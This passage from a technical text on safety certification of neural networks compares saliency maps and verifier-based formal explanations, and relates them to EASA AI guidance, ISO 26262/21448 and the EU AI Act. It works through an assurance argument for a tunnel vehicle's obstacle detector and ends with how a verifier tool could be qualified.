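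The survey also reports that rule-based explanations are persuasive and often make people rely more on a model's output, even when it is wrong. A sufficient explanation is such a rule. It can prove that a network must output "clear" for an image, and an operator could take this as evidence that the tunnel really is clear. The danger is smaller in a hazard analysis, where the engineer already knows that the output is wrong. It would be a mistake to show the same explanation to the person supervising the vehicle without testing how they interpret it.

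### Choosing between the methods

For the rock that the tunnel vehicle missed, a heat map is a sensible first step because it takes almost no computation. If it highlights the bright tunnel exit, the engineer can darken the exit in the recorded image and run the network again. If the network then detects the rock, the engineer has one corrected image and a reason to investigate glare, but no result for other rocks or other light. A verifier is worth the extra computation when the hazard analysis needs a statement about all inputs in a region and the network is small enough to verify.

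| Method | Guarantee | Scale | Cost per input | Readability | Ability to find failing inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map, Grad-CAM | None about other inputs | Large networks; detectors with some adaptation | About two runs of the network | Quick to view, easy to over-interpret | Suggests what to test |
| LIME, SHAP | None about other inputs | Any model the engineer can run | Many runs; seconds to minutes for a small image | A ranking or map whose meaning depends on the settings | Suggests what to test; may rank an irrelevant feature high |
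| Sufficient explanation from a verifier | The recorded output is certain throughout the region if these features stay fixed | Small images and mostly small networks | Seconds to hours | Good with few features, poor with hundreds of pixels | If the recorded output is a failure, every matching input in the region fails |
| Contrastive explanation from a verifier | At least one input in the region gets a different output | Small images and small networks | Seconds to minutes, sometimes hours | Often shorter, but can also contain hundreds of pixels | If the recorded output is correct, the verifier returns an input that fails |

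## What certification asks for and what each explanation can support

In certification, an authority decides whether the evidence for a product's safety is good enough. Aviation is the most useful case for formal explanations and saliency maps because the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has described in detail what it expects of explanations.

EASA is writing new texts because the software standard DO-178C doesn't suit trained networks. Under DO-178C, developers trace every requirement to the code that fulfils it, and back again. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that a network can't be traced this way because no requirement specifies its weights. The paper also argues that networks violate the standard's assumption of deterministic software. That argument is less convincing, since a trained network normally gives the same output for the same input if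 the processor and software stay the same.

### Guidance, proposals and law

EASA's texts on AI are so far either guidance or proposals.

| Text | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 2 | March 2024 | Non-binding guidance, already usable in certification projects |
| NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | Proposed specifications; comments closed in March 2026, and EASA's responses were still outstanding in September |
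| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 3 | June 2026 | Draft guidance; comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024 | Binding law, with obligations that begin in stages |

EASA describes its objectives in Issue 2 as a first usable set, not definitive guidance. The agency may refer to them in a project, but meeting them all does not guarantee approval.

EASA's notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it covers robustness, explainability and human oversight, rules out systems that keep learning in operation, and at first limits how critical an AI system's function may be. The proposal is general, but *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that a second one will apply it to individual areas of aviation.

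Proposed Issue 3 extends the guidance to more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. EASA (2026) also covers "advanced automation", where the human user may be in another place or not present at all.

### Explanations for developers and investigators

Issue 2 separates the explanations that pilots and other users need from those for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators. For the second group, EASA expects the developer to list who needs explanations and why, and to document the methods chosen. The explanations should at least strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help detect bias that remains after training, and support the claim that the network has no unintended behaviour.

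EASA's examples of methods for explaining a single output are local approximations such as LIME, visualizations of the network's internal activity, and saliency maps. Its examples for explaining the network as a whole include finding the inputs that most strongly activate a given part of it. EASA calls these examples illustrative and expects them to change with research. They don't include sufficient explanations, but the objective lets the developer choose the method.

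A developer could therefore meet this objective by documenting a saliency method, without having shown that the network is safe. EASA guards against this by first requiring "learning assurance", which is the evidence about data, training and testing. The agency considers explainability impractical without that evidence, so a company can't make up for poor test data with good explanations.

Vinuesa and colleagues expect more from saliency maps. They compare explaining a model to inspecting a structure, because a map can reveal that a model relies on a spurious correlation, and they propose checking explanations against physical laws. The comparison works for finding faults, but an inspector can check a crack against a maximum acceptable length, and nobody has a comparable limit for a saliency map. The physical check is also easier for airflow, which obeys known equations, than for a photograph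 of a rock.

Issue 2 also treats monitoring and recording as part of explainability. The system should be able to:

- indicate how confident it is in each output, and check that this confidence is high enough;
- check that its inputs stay within the operating domain, in both range and distribution;
- check that its outputs stay within the expected performance limits;
- supply the data that investigators need to reconstruct what happened.

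The last item matters for formal explanations because, after a crash in the tunnel, an engineer can explain why the network missed the rock only if the recorder kept the network's input pixel values. If it kept compressed video, the values will differ slightly, and the network may even detect the rock in the recording.

### Explanations for pilots

Pilots need explanations that help them decide what to do. EASA wants an explanation to be clear and to let the pilot judge whether the system's decision is appropriate. The level of detail should suit the pilot's experience and the time available. For example, if an AI system can lower the landing gear, the crew should know before it does so, because the aircraft will fly differently. EASA sees no benefit in explaining a decision in real time during an emergency.

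A list of 500 pixels would fail this test at any point in a flight. The engineer can still use the list on the ground to identify a dangerous condition and design an alert for it, such as "camera blinded by glare". Such an alert would fit a separate objective in Issue 2, to inform users of unsafe operating conditions early enough for them to act.

Issue 2 also requires the developer to ensure that explanations are valid, but it adds no method for doing so. Formal methods could help. If a pilot is shown an explanation that two measurements determined the system's advice, a verifier may be able to prove that those measurements are sufficient to determine the advice within a stated region. The proof would be feasible for a small network with few inputs, but hardly feasible for one that processes camera images.

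How much explanation the pilot needs depends on the system's role. EASA gives an improved display of nearby aircraft as an example of the lowest level of AI, for which existing cockpit design rules are enough. The display's developers still have to meet the objectives for engineers and investigators, which EASA expects to apply at every level.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, went further and told Halldale that systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use if nobody can understand or track how they process their inputs. A sufficient explanation wouldn't satisfy this demand, because it establishes what the network must output under certain conditions but not how the network calculates that output.

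### Formal methods and the whole operating domain

Issue 2 mentions formal methods in its objective on robustness in adverse conditions, such as snow or fog in front of a camera. EASA considers them promising but limited, in the current state of research, to "local evaluations". Its one detailed suggestion, which uses counterexamples and doesn't require a proof, is to search for adversarial inputs with an optimisation program and then retrain the network on them.

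The word "local" is accurate for images. Every proof about the runway classifier, for instance, concerned a region around one recorded picture. A neighbouring objective requires evidence of stability throughout the operating domain, including its edges and corner cases. Even many such proofs don't meet that objective unless the developer can also argue that the pictures represent the domain.

For the domain as a whole, EASA asks for a statistical guarantee called a generalisation bound. It limits how much worse the network may perform in use than it did during development. One classical bound on this gap is

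√((d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N)

where N is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, and d, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the type of model is. With a million images, d = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the result is 0.23. A classifier that is wrong on 1% of its training images could then be wrong on up to 24% of new ones, which is useless as safety evidence. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks. It accepts that developers may instead derive a bound from a large separate test set, which doesn't depend on the model's flexibility.

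Even a tight bound applies only on average across the domain, so a network can satisfy it while failing every time in one rare condition. A formal explanation can describe that condition.

Issue 2 also asks developers to set a tolerance for differences between the trained network's outputs and those of the version on the aircraft. An engineer can use this tolerance, like the limit on rounding errors, to set the minimum lead the verifier must prove. But the tolerance has to hold throughout the input region, which a comparison on test images alone doesn't establish.

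### Hazards and explanations for a traffic detector

EASA has tried parts of this approach with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) reports on this joint study of a network that detects other aircraft in camera images. The project ran from July 2020 to May 2021, and its findings don't bind EASA in any later approval.

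The study includes both a functional hazard assessment and an analysis of explainability. In a functional hazard assessment, analysts list the ways each of the system's functions could be lost or go wrong, and rate the consequences. For a traffic detector, one entry would be "aircraft on a collision course, no alert" and another "alert, but no aircraft", similar to the two rows for the tunnel vehicle. The results help decide how strict the development of each component has to be. Cima and colleagues therefore define the hazards and failure conditions to which the network contributes, and divide the required assurance between the network and the components around it.

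Their work on explainability starts instead with a survey of the available techniques and looks for gaps in learning assurance that these techniques could fill. An engineer who worked only from such a survey might explain whichever outputs look interesting. Starting from the hazard assessment leads the engineer to explain missed aircraft first and to give false alerts attention in proportion to their consequences.

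The study's development process also includes a step where explanations of missed aircraft fit. The process resembles the usual V-shaped one, in which each design step has a matching verification step, but adds a second V for data and training. After training, the developers evaluate the network on test data, which includes understanding its failures. Explanations can help at this step, and the developers can pass what they learn to the safety assessment. They then convert the network for the aircraft's computer and have to check that the earlier guarantees still hold.

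### Road vehicles and the AI Act

For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electronics and software, while ISO 21448 deals with triggering conditions. A proven condition such as "still obstacle in glare" is therefore useful to an engineer who follows ISO 21448. ISO/IEC (2025), in material on a draft specification for testing AI systems, lists ISO 26262 and its industrial and railway counterparts among the standards that recommend formal verification for safety-critical software.

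That recommendation is harder to follow for a network, which has no full specification to check against. It also doesn't require anyone to explain individual outputs.

The EU AI Act applies to aviation mainly through an amendment to the EU's basic aviation regulation, and to cars through amendments to the rules on vehicle approval. EASA's proposed specifications are one result. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* relates some of the agency's objectives to four of the Act's articles, on risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight. The risk management article requires providers of high-risk systems to identify and analyse known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

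A list of conditions in which a detector fails would help with that analysis. But none of the four articles prescribes a method of explanation, so a company's choice between a verifier and saliency maps doesn't by itself determine whether it complies with the Act.

### An assurance argument for the missed obstacle

An engineer can tell how much a particular explanation proves only from an assurance argument, not from any of these texts. In such an argument, the engineer divides a claim about the system into smaller claims until each has evidence. Suppose the top claim for the tunnel vehicle is that it misses at most one obstacle in 1,000. Suppose also that a large image network computes the four features (contrast, motion, size and glare), and that the four-feature classifier uses them to decide between "obstacle" and "clear".

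The solver has proved that four rules cover all of the classifier's misses, and three of the rules include glare. An obvious remedy is to stop the vehicle whenever there is glare. The remaining misses would then all involve small, still, low-contrast obstacles without glare.

This remedy achieves little. With the frequencies assumed earlier (glare in 4% of situations, each other feature present half the time), the classifier misses 15.5% of all obstacles, and it still misses 12.5% of those without glare. An engineer who had explained only the case of the rock in the glare might have considered the problem solved.

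The engineer therefore adds a laser scanner to detect the obstacles that the classifier misses. If the scanner misses a share p of them, the vehicle misses 0.125 · p of all obstacles it meets without glare. This is at most 0.001 only if p is at most 0.008, so the scanner has to detect at least 99.2% of small, still, low-contrast obstacles.

The proof also reduces the testing needed. To show with 95% confidence that the complete vehicle misses fewer than one obstacle in 1,000, an engineer without the proof would need 2,995 independent encounters with no miss, since 0.999²⁹⁹⁵ is just under 0.05. With the proof, the engineer can test the scanner on only the one kind of obstacle that the classifier misses, and 373 encounters with no miss are enough, since 0.992³⁷³ is also just under 0.05.

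The smaller number depends on several other claims, and most of them need a different kind of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier misses every still obstacle in glare | Sufficient explanation {glare, still} | An error in the solver |
| Without glare, it misses only small, still, low-contrast obstacles | Proof that the four rules cover every miss | An error in the solver; inputs outside the 16 combinations |
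| The image network recognises glare by the bright tunnel exit | Saliency map, then new runs with the exit darkened | Other cues in other images |
| The image network reports the features correctly | Tests on labelled recordings | Recordings that don't represent the tunnel |
| One obstacle in eight without glare is small, still and low-contrast | Counts from operation | Too few recorded obstacles |
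| The scanner detects 99.2% of these obstacles | 373 test encounters without a miss | Test rocks that are easier to detect than real ones |
| Conditions stay as they were in the tests | Runtime monitoring, with a stop if they change | Changes that the monitor can't recognise |

The first claim justifies a restriction because it shows that the classifier can't handle still obstacles in glare. It doesn't help show that the vehicle is safe elsewhere. That requires the second claim, which needs the complete list of rules.

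Both proofs concern the features that the image network outputs. If the network overestimates the size of a small rock, the classifier may well detect it, but if it underestimates the size of a large rock, the classifier can miss it, even though the proof seemed to rule that out. The image network is too large for a verifier to check, so the engineer has to rely on its measured error rates.

The saliency map helps the engineer decide what to test. If the map for "glare" highlights the tunnel exit, the network may be using a sensible cue. If it highlights a reflection on the vehicle's own bonnet, the engineer has probably found a fault. Some saliency methods produce almost the same map for a network with random weights, so the map should not be used as evidence by itself in the argument. The evidence comes from the new runs with a darkened exit.

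Runtime monitoring covers what nobody can establish in advance, and it corresponds to EASA's objective of checking that inputs stay within the operating domain. If smoke fills the tunnel and the tests included no smoke, the vehicle has to detect that the images no longer resemble those in the tests. The monitor also needs testing, including under conditions its developers didn't use to design it.

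The argument would be much weaker if one image network made the whole decision. The engineer could prove statements about regions around recorded pictures, but no solver could show that a short list of rules covers every miss. Explanations would still help find failures and choose tests, but the top claim would depend on the full 2,995 encounters and on monitoring.

### Qualifying the verifier

Two rows of the table depend on the solver being right, so an authority may ask the company to qualify it, that is, to show that it is reliable enough for how the company uses it. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) says that an AI-based tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently checks its output. If a safety-related activity relies on the output without such a check, the tool needs qualification at a level that matches the risk.

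A solver or verifier is conventional software, but the same reasoning applies to it. Under a similar objective in Issue 2, developers should state what they rely on the software used in training for and qualify it accordingly. Issue 2 mentions DO-330, the aviation standard for tool qualification, only in connection with models that imitate simulations that need more computation, and leaves the details to a later issue.

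The principle applies differently to each of a verifier's possible outputs. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, so a contrastive explanation requires little trust in the tool that found it. An "unknown" takes up time but doesn't create a false claim. Sufficient explanations depend on "proved" results, and a wrong "proved" is the dangerous output because the engineer would then leave out tests that might have exposed the failure.

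To qualify a verifier for this use, a company would probably have to do the following:

1. Write down the intended use, including the types of network layer, the number format and the kinds of statement to prove.
2. Test the installed version on cases with known answers, among them networks with planted counterexamples.
3. Review known bugs and exclude the functions they affect.
4. Fix the version of the verifier and of any external solver it calls, and repeat the tests after every update.

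If the verifier produces proof certificates, the company could qualify the small program that checks them instead of qualifying the verifier. The company would still have to check that the query describes the right network and the right region.

Under this principle, the program that draws a saliency map needs no qualification if the engineer uses the map only to choose a test and then runs the test separately. If the argument relied on the map itself, the program would be hard to qualify. The company could test whether the program calculates its formula correctly, but not whether the map is right, because there is usually no agreed correct map to compare it with.

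### Certified products

No publicly known certified product seems to base its safety case on formal explanations or saliency maps. This is weak evidence that manufacturers don't use these methods, because they rarely publish the documents they submit to an authority. A manufacturer could also have used either method during development without anyone outside the company knowing.

The first AI systems approved in aviation may have fairly limited functions. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, names systems that warn of a runway overrun as likely to come first, followed by traffic detection. Neither function by itself requires a formal explanation, and approval would not show that the developers had used one.

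Medical devices have a longer record of approvals, but public information about them is also incomplete. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (2026) describes gaps in reporting on the trustworthiness of AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. It recommends that manufacturers keep assessing their devices after approval, because patients, data and patterns of use change, and that they report what they will do if performance declines. For a device whose safety case included a formal explanation, continued assessment would mean checking whether new patients' data still fall within the input region the proof covers.
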